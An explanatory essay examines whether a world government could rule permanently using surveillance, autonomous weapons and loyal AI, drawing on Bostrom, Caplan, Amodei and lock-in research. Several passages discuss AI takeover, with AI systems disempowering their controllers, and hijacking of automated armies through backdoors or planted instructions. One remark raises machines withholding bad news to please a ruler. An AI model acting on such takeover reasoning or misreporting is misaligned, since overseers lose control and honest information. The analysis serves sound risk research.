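# How a permanent world power could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent internal challenge

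## What a singleton is and what could threaten it from within

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent threats to its existence and supremacy, whether they arise inside or outside its domain. It can also control the major features of that domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The definition applies whoever or whatever the agency is, and whether or not it governs well.

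Most of the worry about singletons is about a world dictatorship that never ends because its rulers can watch everyone and use force without anyone's cooperation. Bostrom raised the possibility of permanence in two sentences at the end of a short note, and other writers have since based many arguments on it. Whether surveillance and automated weapons could make a ruler permanent is a question for political scientists, historians and engineers as much as for philosophers.

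### What counts as a singleton

A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would count as a singleton. So would a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton might not have a government. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

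A singleton does not have to be oppressive. It could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does, with its inhabitants or their elected representatives setting its goals. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might operate so far in the background that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom also sees benefits, mostly in solving coordination problems, where separate powers each act sensibly for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. A singleton could stop arms races, including races to build weapons that might cause extinction. It could prevent a scramble for space that uses up shared resources. If it existed early enough, it could also keep a single state or clique from seizing a decisive technology and using it against the rest of humanity.

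The main drawback of a singleton is that civilisation has no other government to fall back on if the singleton goes bad. When a state goes bad today, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, and better-run societies give reformers something to copy. Bostrom notes that people under a bad singleton would have none of these protections.

He wrote that, once formed, "a future singleton might be perpetually stable" if "surveillance, mind control, and other security technologies" develop far enough to keep internal challenges from emerging. He did not argue that they would develop that far, and he thought wider use of cryptography might make strongly centralised singletons harder to form.

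By definition, a singleton can prevent internal threats, including revolts. The open questions are whether any real ruler could acquire that power and how long the ruler could keep it.

Bostrom's passage does not mention weapons. Later writers introduced them, but Minardi (2020), in the BBC article *The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'*, which the site Annabaa (2020) reposted, says Bostrom's singleton would use "surveillance or autonomous weapons" to hold off internal challenges. A better source for the idea is Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance, which the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours quotes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Dafoe says autonomous weapons, lie detection, social manipulation and ubiquitous sensors could enable "robust totalitarianism". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons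 could together let a small group entrench its control over society, perhaps permanently.

Mind control now gets less attention, or is reduced to something milder such as propaganda. It would act earlier than surveillance, because people who cannot want a different ruler would never become challengers who need to be found. Evidence about cameras and drones therefore bears on only part of what Bostrom had in mind.

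Two related terms, stable totalitarianism and lock-in, overlap with "singleton". Stable totalitarianism is total control over a society for a very long time, perhaps forever. It does not require a singleton, and 80,000 Hours includes the case of a regime that entrenches itself in only one large country. Lock-in is broader and means that some features of a civilisation become extremely unlikely ever to change. Those features could be a constitution or a religion as well as a dictatorship.

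### Why the main threat would come from inside

80,000 Hours attributes the fall of totalitarian regimes to some mix of outside competition, internal resistance and succession problems. War brought down Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. A singleton has no outside enemies left. The usual explanation is that it gained a technological monopoly, a lead in decisive technologies that it can use to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom suggests the breakthrough could come in AI or molecular nanotechnology. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, the leader then monitors everyone else's technical progress and uses physical or cyber weapons against anyone who shows signs of building power.

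A singleton could also form by agreement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider major powers agreeing to stronger global government to manage very fast technological change. This would remove outside competitors as surely as conquest would, and a would-be dictator could then try to capture that government.

Losing its rivals would also help a dictatorship by removing a source of opposition at home. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on the website Econlib (2005) that as long as free societies exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to them, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. A single world government would not face this dilemma.

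In estimates quoted by 80,000 Hours, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His figure drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Caplan says himself that these are guesses, but the 250-fold gap between the last two shows how much of his worry depends on the absence of other countries.

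With no outsiders left, the main human threat to the ruler is an internal challenge, meaning one from within the ruler's own domain. Natural disasters and the ruler's own machines would also remain threats. Internal challenges take several forms, and a given tool works better against some than others.

The internal threat most people picture is revolt from below, in which ordinary people protest, strike, take up arms or stop obeying in such numbers that the government cannot function. Organising that many people requires communication, which surveillance can detect.

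A coup begins much closer to the ruler. Every dictator so far has needed enforcers, the people who carry out coercion, such as soldiers, police, analysts and the officials who direct them. Enforcers can seize power for themselves, or they can defect by refusing orders or siding with a challenger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces may overthrow a government that antagonises them too much, or stand aside while someone else does, and that even forces that stay in place can decline particular orders. A coup plot may involve only a handful of people, some of whom run the surveillance.

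A regime can change without a plot when its ruler dies or steps down, because the successor may want something different. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Soviet Union, which collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Caplan calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. Surveillance seems weakest against this threat, because a future reformer may do nothing suspicious before taking office and then controls the surveillance system.

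### How a ruler suppresses a challenge

To stop a revolt or a coup, a ruler has to observe the population, identify the people who pose a threat, decide what to do about them, and use force. Each of these steps uses different tools and can fail in different ways.

Mass surveillance, the collection and analysis of information on whole populations, serves the first step. Older policing, by contrast, mostly watched named suspects. States carried out mass surveillance long before AI, but they needed many people to read mail and listen to calls. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) identifies the fall in cost and labour as the main change AI brings.

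Identifying threats is harder than collecting data, because recordings of everyone don't show who is a threat. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Such inferences will sometimes be wrong, so the system will flag some harmless people as threats (false positives) and miss some real threats (false negatives). How much these errors matter depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait being tested for. If ten people in a city of a million are plotting, the base rate is 0.001%. When the trait is that rare, even a fairly accurate test will flag far more harmless people than plotters.

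Someone then has to decide whether the flagged person is dangerous and whether an arrest would scare off others or enrage them. Officials make these judgements now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that loyal automated bureaucracies could take over much of the work. This step gets less attention than cameras and drones do, even though even excellent surveillance is of little use to a government that keeps misreading what it finds.

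Force is the last step, and autonomous weapons can provide it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a remotely piloted drone needs a person to choose the target, and that person could refuse. A ruler who uses surveillance to identify organisers early needs less force. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government.

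Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, names four tools of repression that fit this sequence fairly well. The Decoder lists them as AI-powered mass surveillance, swarms of fully autonomous weapons, personalised propaganda that runs for years, and strategic advice from AI. Surveillance serves observation, the weapons serve force, and the advice serves the decision. Propaganda is separate, as mind control was for Bostrom, because it works on people before they become challengers.

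### People who rule with AI, and AI that rules

Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both a dictator with obedient machines and a machine that nobody controls. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat these as separate dangers. In what they call AI takeover, AI systems with their own goals disempower the people trying to control them. In the dictator's case, the AI follows orders and replaces supporters who could otherwise leave. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, would increase both dangers. A dictator with AGI could in principle replace analysts, officials and commanders, and with capable robots could replace ordinary soldiers too.

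A human dictator and an AI ruler face different internal threats. The dictator grows old and has to worry about threats from both people and machines. An AI ruler need not die and may employ no human enforcers, so it faces neither defection nor succession in the ordinary sense, though it would have to control its own copies and successors. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who instructs an AI system to keep pursuing certain goals after the dictator's death. This case falls between the two because no person would then be ruling, but a person would have chosen the goals.

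The evidence on surveillance and weapons applies mostly to human rulers who use AI, because every regime studied so far has been run by people.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that such a ruler could prevent internal challenge forever combines several claims, and different evidence bears on each:

1. The ruler can find challengers in time.
2. The ruler can apply force without human consent.
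3. The machines stay obedient.
4. All this continues indefinitely.

Tests of error rates and studies of whether places with more surveillance see less unrest both bear on the first premise. The difficult part is "in time", because Bostrom wrote of preventing challenges from emerging, which requires early detection. Finding the leaders of an uprising a year beforehand is much harder than finding them once the crowd is in the square.

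The second premise is about enforcers. Amodei argues that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to object to. How close we are to such an army depends on how many people are still needed to launch, repair, supply and command the drones. If a few hundred technicians can ground the fleet, the ruler still needs their consent.

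Writers disagree most directly about the third. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Its reasoning is that threats do not deter an autonomous AI agent and the agent feels no attachment to the regime, so it may break the law or act against the government. That conclusion does not follow so easily, because ordinary software feels neither fear nor loyalty, and much of it does what its operators want. The conclusion also depends on authoritarian governments failing to align advanced AI with their aims. The paper does predict this, but whether the prediction holds is partly a technical matter.

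A singleton also has to keep control of its automated military, because an army that obeys whoever holds the controls would obey a rival who seized them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could take over such a military through hacking, a hidden backdoor, instructions planted by an insider, or political subversion. Automation might therefore make coups easier even if it makes revolt harder.

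The first three premises can partly substitute for one another. A ruler with overwhelming automated force could miss some plots at first and still crush them later. A ruler with excellent surveillance of the officer corps might manage with human soldiers, since soldiers who expect to be caught are less free to refuse orders. The failure of one premise therefore weakens the claim but does not always defeat it.

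To be perpetual in the strict sense, a regime would have to keep lowering its yearly risk of falling towards zero. If that risk stayed at one in a thousand, the regime would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a global totalitarian regime would be a grave matter even if a successful revolution remained possible, so long as it was very unlikely.

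## Arguments that such rule could last indefinitely

Arguments that a regime could rule indefinitely start from the reasons earlier dictatorships ended. If new technology or a world government could remove each of those reasons, the short lives of past regimes would be weak evidence about how long a future one might last.

### Succession without an outside world

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He thinks they could have lasted much longer, though he admits that there are few cases to go on. He counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point because the events were so interconnected. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even while their policies starved millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions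 were better. In Caplan's view, the system ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

Caplan takes from George Orwell's novel *1984* the idea that a ruling class is safe as long as it keeps its conviction, so the danger lies with the party's own leaders. He thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if its leadership had considered only hardliners for the top job in 1985. A regime can protect its leaders' conviction by shutting out freer countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but Caplan expects this to help for only a few generations. By then, the regime would be weak enough for foreign states to remove it at little risk to themselves.

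A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely because no rival state could overtake it. Caplan adds that stagnation might help it survive, since rulers can enforce a ban on all change more reliably than a ban on only the changes that threaten them. He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was. The risk for those states is that one of them splits and a breakaway country liberalises.

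Caplan accepts that surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, but doubts that it would make totalitarianism last longer. He argues that the Soviet state after Stalin kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that cameras would do little to expose secret doubters inside the party. He is more worried about technologies that would affect who becomes leader and how often a new one must be chosen. They include brain scans that reveal a candidate's real opinions, genetic screening for conformity, drugs that make people docile, and life extension. Of the tools Bostrom listed in 2005, Caplan takes mind control more seriously than surveillance.

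Caplan and Bostrom also disagree about how a world government would arise. Bostrom suggests it could come about through a technological monopoly, but Caplan thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep one long enough to subdue the rest of the world. He expects unification to come gradually and democratically, through regional unions or a global environmental agency, and fears that the resulting government could then decay. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who want a world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for a greater risk.

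### A surveillance system for the whole world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later described the kind of system such people might ask for. According to 80,000 Hours, some people wrongly portray the paper as advocating a global surveillance state. Bostrom supposes that somebody discovers an easy way to destroy a city, using materials too common to restrict. Perhaps more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. States would then need to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack, and some global authority would have to make sure that every state did so.

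In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a device around the neck that he calls a "freedom tag", a name chosen for its Orwellian sound. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and it can withhold names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

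Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. He does not say when monitoring would reach that price, though he thought falling costs for cameras, data and computing might make it affordable soon.

Bostrom's surveillance design is well suited to its purpose of catching someone physically preparing a weapon. It would work less well against a palace coup, where the plotters may do nothing but talk. It also employs many officers, inspectors and police, so a ruler who relied on it would still depend on enforcers. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A ruler equally willing to jail the innocent could use a fairly inaccurate test for identifying plotters, at least until the arrests provoked resistance.

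Like Caplan, Bostrom warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a harmful ideology that captured a world government might never again allow the political experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A surveillance system kept on standby would carry some of this risk too. He thinks people who want protection may have to build one in advance, because construction would take years and the threat might give only days of warning. A well-meaning government could therefore leave the system to a worse successor. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. He takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

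### Replacing everyone a ruler depends on

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed technical argument. They ask whether an institution with AGI could pursue a fixed goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The goal could be a dictator's, a ban on certain weapons, or a guarantee of democratic decisions. They assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. When they consider threats from other people, they also assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that permanence would be feasible under those conditions but say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

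They begin with four reasons why governments have been unstable in the past:

- **Foreign intervention.** The Spanish conquered the Aztecs, and an American fleet's visit in 1853 pushed Japan to take up guns again after almost giving them up. A world government would face no foreigners.
- **Ageing and death.** Leaders die and new generations replace old ones. AI systems need not die, and medicine might end ageing in people.
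- **New technologies that favour new values.** Farming encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The authors think such shifts decide who holds power only when the competing groups are fairly equal to begin with.
- **Rebellion.** Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. Others are strong enough to win even when the state's supporters fight them.

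The researcher Anders Sandberg found in an analysis that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. This counts against Caplan's worry about life extension, although Stalin and Mao were much more secure than the average dictator.

The institution must next preserve its goal, which writing does poorly. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views to show what they would have thought about a modern technology. An institution with AGI could instead store an entire artificial mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, and run it whenever a new case needed a ruling.

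Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Each extra pair cuts the error roughly thirtyfold. Regularly comparing the copies and repairing faulty ones keeps errors from building up. Computation can be protected the same way, with several machines performing each part and passing on the most common answer. The extra work grows slowly enough to stay manageable even for enormous calculations.

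This argument depends on errors in different copies being independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the institution would spread its copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

The institution then has to replace its human supporters with aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The authors concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, but they think a dominant ruler would face an easier version of the problem than AI developers do now. Human-level AI would be enough, and the ruler could ban competing systems, so its engineers could use slow and expensive methods, such as detailed study of a system's internal reasoning. The ruler might also accept a slight mismatch in values if the alternative was to hand power to successive generations of human heirs.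 If alignment fails altogether, the authors expect misaligned machines to rule, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

Aligned machines would do the work of soldiers, police and administrators and would produce energy and goods, so people could no longer weaken the ruler by striking or refusing to cooperate. Opponents would have to do active harm, and the last step in the argument is that the ruler would be too strong for that to succeed.

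The paper suggests that a dominant institution could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, over 600 times Bostrom's figure of $140, so the idea relies on the large further price falls that the paper predicts. The paper also suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space. It could probably leave speech alone, because critics cannot win over machines whose loyalty is fixed. A permanent singleton might therefore interfere less in daily life than past totalitarian states did.

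Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that goals could be stored and that an already dominant institution could be defended. They are less certain that AI systems could be made loyal and kept loyal. They know of no credible objection that rules out total stability, but they cannot identify and exclude every way goals might drift. They are most confident that stability is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation.

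### Drone armies and lists of the disloyal

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei applies the argument to AI that could do most or all human jobs, which he suspects will arrive in much less than five years. He describes an automated army of millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful one. Such a force might defeat any army in the world and also follow every citizen around.

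Amodei thinks powerful AI could break into most computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Such a list would be meant to catch the secret doubters inside the party whom Caplan thought surveillance would miss. Amodei offers this capability as a plausible extrapolation and cites no test of it. Even a perfect list would leave out an heir who is loyal today but changes course after ten years in power.

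Amodei considers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter a country from conquering the world with drones. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never offer a clear moment for a nuclear response. Another objection is that defences will improve alongside attacks. Amodei thinks this is true only for defenders who have comparable AI, and he worries that the leader's advantage could keep growing because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If he is right, Caplan was too quick to dismiss a lasting technological monopoly.

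Amodei thinks that even a balance of power between countries would not remove the danger, because several autocracies might hold each other in check while each repressed its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. He also worries about democracies, because a handful of people might be able to operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He lists AI companies as possible abusers too, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

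### How fast the risk would have to fall

Amodei writes that AI-enabled repression could be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. This is a much weaker claim than saying it would be permanent.

A regime with a 20% chance of collapsing in any given century has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries (0.8 to the tenth power) and about a one in five billion chance of surviving a hundred. Any constant risk of collapse, however small, pushes the chance of survival toward zero over time.

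If the regime's risk of falling is 20% in the first century and halves every century after that, its chance of surviving forever is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 65%. Its chance of lasting three centuries is 68%, so all later centuries combined lower its chance of survival by only about three percentage points.

For the regime to last indefinitely, its risk of collapse has to fall fast enough. If a 20% risk per century is divided by the number of the century, it goes 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on. The risk approaches zero, but the regime still collapses eventually.

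| Risk of collapse per century | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | Effectively 0 | 0 |
| 20% divided by the number of the century | 54% | 34% | 14% | 0 |
| Starts at 20% and halves each century | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A regime can last forever only if its risks of falling, added up over all future centuries, come to a finite total. The halving risks add up to 40%. The total for the middle row grows without limit, but so slowly that the regime has a 14% chance of lasting a million years. For the people living under it, such a regime would be little better than a permanent one.

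The 20% is only an illustration, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a risk might fall in this way. A dominant power could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time for research that made it secure for a few centuries, and so on. It would not need the technology for total stability at the start. To keep halving its risk every century, though, it would have to reach about 0.04% per century by the tenth century of its rule and about one in 2.6 million by the twentieth.

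Small risks also add up over time for free societies. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in the 2021 post *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society that has avoided lock-in can still fall into it later, while a society that chooses lock-in even briefly may never get out. If the world had a steady 1% chance per century of falling into a permanent dictatorship, the chance that it would do so within 10,000 years would be about 63%. A free world could escape this only by lowering its risk, just as a dictatorship would have to lower its own risk of ending.

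### Drift, rivals and unknown causes of failure

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it does not stop a correctly running program from changing its goals as it learns. An AI that governs a world has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, new experience could gradually alter them.

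Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer several remedies. The institution could often reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts and have them compare conclusions. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, and could test the more experienced ones in simulations they could not tell apart from real life. If some idea kept corrupting the systems, the institution could block it. In the extreme case, it could forbid all new philosophy and technology.

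These measures have drawbacks. A mind that knows little about the present may keep its goals from drifting but misjudge a changed world, and a civilisation that stops inventing things might not leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. As Caplan saw, these drawbacks may matter little for a long time in a world without rivals. A human dictator must also decide whether to keep the power to change the machines' goals. If the dictator keeps it, anyone who inherits or steals it could use it to end the regime. A dictator who gives it up loses control and may regret the instructions without being able to change them.

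Competition between societies is a different kind of obstacle to permanent rule. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson disagrees with the book about value lock-in, by which he means a future point at which the values that control actions stop changing. An earlier critique on Hanson's blog, to which Karnofsky had already responded, argued that a government with complete control at home can still face attack from outside and that this pressure could keep the world changing.

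Karnofsky accepts that technology seems less likely to end military competition than to end ageing or natural disasters, but he sees three ways it still could. The first developer of advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to leave each other alone. Or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. He describes his treatment of lock-in as underdeveloped and says he is far from confident in it.

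A singleton has no outside rivals by definition, so Hanson's objection mostly concerns whether one could form and stay unified. Distant colonies or competing agencies might become rivals over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that every colony could carry the same stored goals, along with rules fixed in advance for settling differences. That works if the goals do not drift, which depends on the remedies above.

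The hardest objection to answer is that something unforeseen will eventually go wrong, but some dangers can be estimated. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a natural catastrophe that permanently ends civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors expect a civilisation run by AI to do better, because it could survive years of darkened skies on nuclear power or stored energy.

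Attacks on the machines are more troubling, and the paper identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control a ruler would need. Keeping many copies protects against random damage, but identical copies share the same flaws, so an attack that deceives one can deceive them all. A majority vote among them would then not help. Giving the copies different backgrounds, which the paper suggests for other reasons, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

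Caplan also expects nasty surprises because people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Machines need not have that fear, but a ruler who rewards them for agreement could lead them to withhold bad news too.

Unknown dangers are a strong argument against literally permanent rule, but they do little to rule out a regime that lasts a thousand years. The regime whose risk halves each century would still have about a 65% chance of lasting a thousand years if unforeseen causes kept that risk from ever falling below 0.1% per century. Its chance of lasting a million years would be about one in 34,000.

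### Published estimates

Few people have estimated how likely such lasting rule is. The best-known estimate is Caplan's 5% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government. He raises this to 25% for a world reduced to one country, so his overall 5% implies no more than about a 20% chance of that reduction happening. He also gives figures for genetic screening for personality. If it becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate falls to 3% if parents remain free to use it as they like, and rises to 10% if governments regulate it extensively. Screening therefore changes his estimate far less than the number of countries does. He bases his numbers on his reading of a few twentieth-century regimes and his judgement about political trends.

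For roughly the next century, 80,000 Hours puts the chance that technology will make entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that someone will then try at 25%, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5%. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. The charity says it is very uncertain about all three figures, and the last matters most because it is so low. If half of all attempts would succeed, the total would be about 3%. The 5% is partly based on the charity's expectation that the rest of the world would resist, so it would have to rise if people relied on the low estimate and stopped resisting.

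If the charity's 0.3% applied to each of the next ten centuries, the total would be about 3%. That is close to Caplan's 5%, but the similarity is little evidence that either figure is right. The charity counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, which Caplan does not. It also quotes his figure alongside its own, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, and they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates cover only whether such stability is possible. They give no probabilities for the other steps required: somebody would still have to gain control of the world, want to keep it for ever and build the machines correctly.

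## Models of why rulers depend on the people who enforce their orders

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a dominant ruler could replace human supporters with loyal machines. The ruler's gain would depend on how much trouble the supporters cause now, and political scientists have built several simple models of this trouble. The people in these models weigh what they could win against what they could lose. Real soldiers also act from habit, belief and shame, so the models are more useful for judging whether a new technology would make an enforcer more or less likely to obey than for predicting how often coups will happen.

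### Guards strong enough to take over

All rulers need armed protectors, but a force strong enough to protect them can also remove them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can build a powerful army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk defeat by other enemies. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) begins with Machiavelli's version, in which a capable mercenary captain pursues his own greatness and an incapable one ruins his employer.

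They think the usual reasoning leaves something out, because a general who seizes power also takes over the ruler's enemies. In their model, the general draws a benefit *b* from the existing order, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling in person). Let *m* be the general's strength as a multiple of the ruler's own defences, such as loyal militias. A coup succeeds with probability m/(m + 1) and has a fixed cost *c*. Whoever holds power then has to beat a threat of size *T*, foreign or domestic, and the general's forces manage that with probability m/(m + T). Leaving aside differences in competence, the general stays loyal if

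b × m/(m + T) ≥ m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.4, c is 0.1 and the general is three times as strong as the ruler's defences, so a coup would work 75% of the time. Against a threat of size 9, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup about 0.09, so the general stays loyal. If the threat almost disappears, loyalty is worth 0.40 and a coup 0.65, so the general attempts a coup.

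A singleton's ruler who had defeated every rival and pacified the population would also have removed the danger that kept the generals loyal. The obvious remedy is a smaller army. With the same figures, cutting the general's strength to match the ruler's own defences makes a coup worth 0.40, no better than loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always keep the army loyal this way, though sometimes the army ends up less effective.

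The balance fails when commanders know more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the danger gives the army too much power, and officers who know the danger is smaller can safely overthrow the ruler. In a world state, nearly every threat would be domestic, so the people running the surveillance would know best how dangerous the population was.

Guards can also betray a ruler by failing to defend the regime. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old one. In his account, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. By this reasoning, a world government would be in more danger from rebels who offered to let officers keep their posts than from rebels who threatened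 to kill them.

### Choosing loyal people over capable ones

Rulers have often protected themselves by appointing mediocre officials. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, cites Hannah Arendt's remark that regimes preferred "crackpots and fools" because their lack of talent guaranteed their loyalty. The resulting government makes poor decisions and handles crises badly. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

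Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator's choice of vizier in a 2011 article. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the model, a capable vizier is better at telling whether an enemy is weak or strong, and that knowledge makes betrayal more tempting. The ruler therefore hires someone less capable, who also costs less, but avoids complete fools because they would waste resources on threats that did not require them.

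McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this model has nothing to do with the vizier's ability to defeat the enemy, which is usually why a ruler wants competent people. They also argue that talent costs the ruler nothing, whereas weapons and troops are expensive, so a worried ruler should appoint good officers and give them smaller forces. In support, they examine what happened to Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran-Iraq war. Paine notes in *Crafting the Dictator's Military* that some dictators prefer professional armies, which are more efficient at repressing threats from outside the regime.

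If these critics are right, past rulers did not always have to rely on incompetent officers, and automation would improve a ruler's government by less than the trade-off suggests. A ruler with capable officers would still have to worry about their loyalty.

### Why a small inner circle is cheap to keep

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, describes how leaders keep the loyalty of the people they depend on. The selectorate is everyone who might influence the choice of leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. Leaders secure support by providing public goods, which benefit everybody, and private goods, which go only to the coalition.

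*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) restates the model. A challenger has to lure away at least one member of the current coalition and can offer that person a lot immediately, but cannot credibly promise a place in the next coalition. If a coalition of 300 comes from a selectorate of 10,000, a defector has only a 3% chance of receiving private goods later. Supporters of the current leader continue to receive them, so the leader can pay less than the challenger offers and keep the difference. Loyalty costs the leader least when the coalition is small and the pool of possible replacements is large.

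A leader's ability to pay supporters less than a challenger offers depends on their feeling safe in the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the leader never changes the coalition, but Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein purged theirs repeatedly. Zeilberger models the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their future under the current leader as under a challenger. The leader then has to match the challenger's best offer and has nothing left over. Real regimes fall between these extremes, since supporters learn even a murderous ruler's habits over time. Members of an inner circle may therefore gain from some instability in their own ranks, because it raises what the ruler has to pay them.

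### What obedience costs

A simple inequality brings these ideas together for a single enforcer. Let *w* be the pay for obeying, *q* the chance that defection succeeds, *B* the reward if it does and *F* the punishment if it fails. The enforcer obeys if

w ≥ qB − (1 − q)F

The table sets B at 100 and F at 50. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that defection succeeds | Expected reward | Expected punishment | Pay needed for obedience |
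|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| 33% | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 80 | 10 | 70 |

Below one chance in three, fear alone keeps the enforcer in line.

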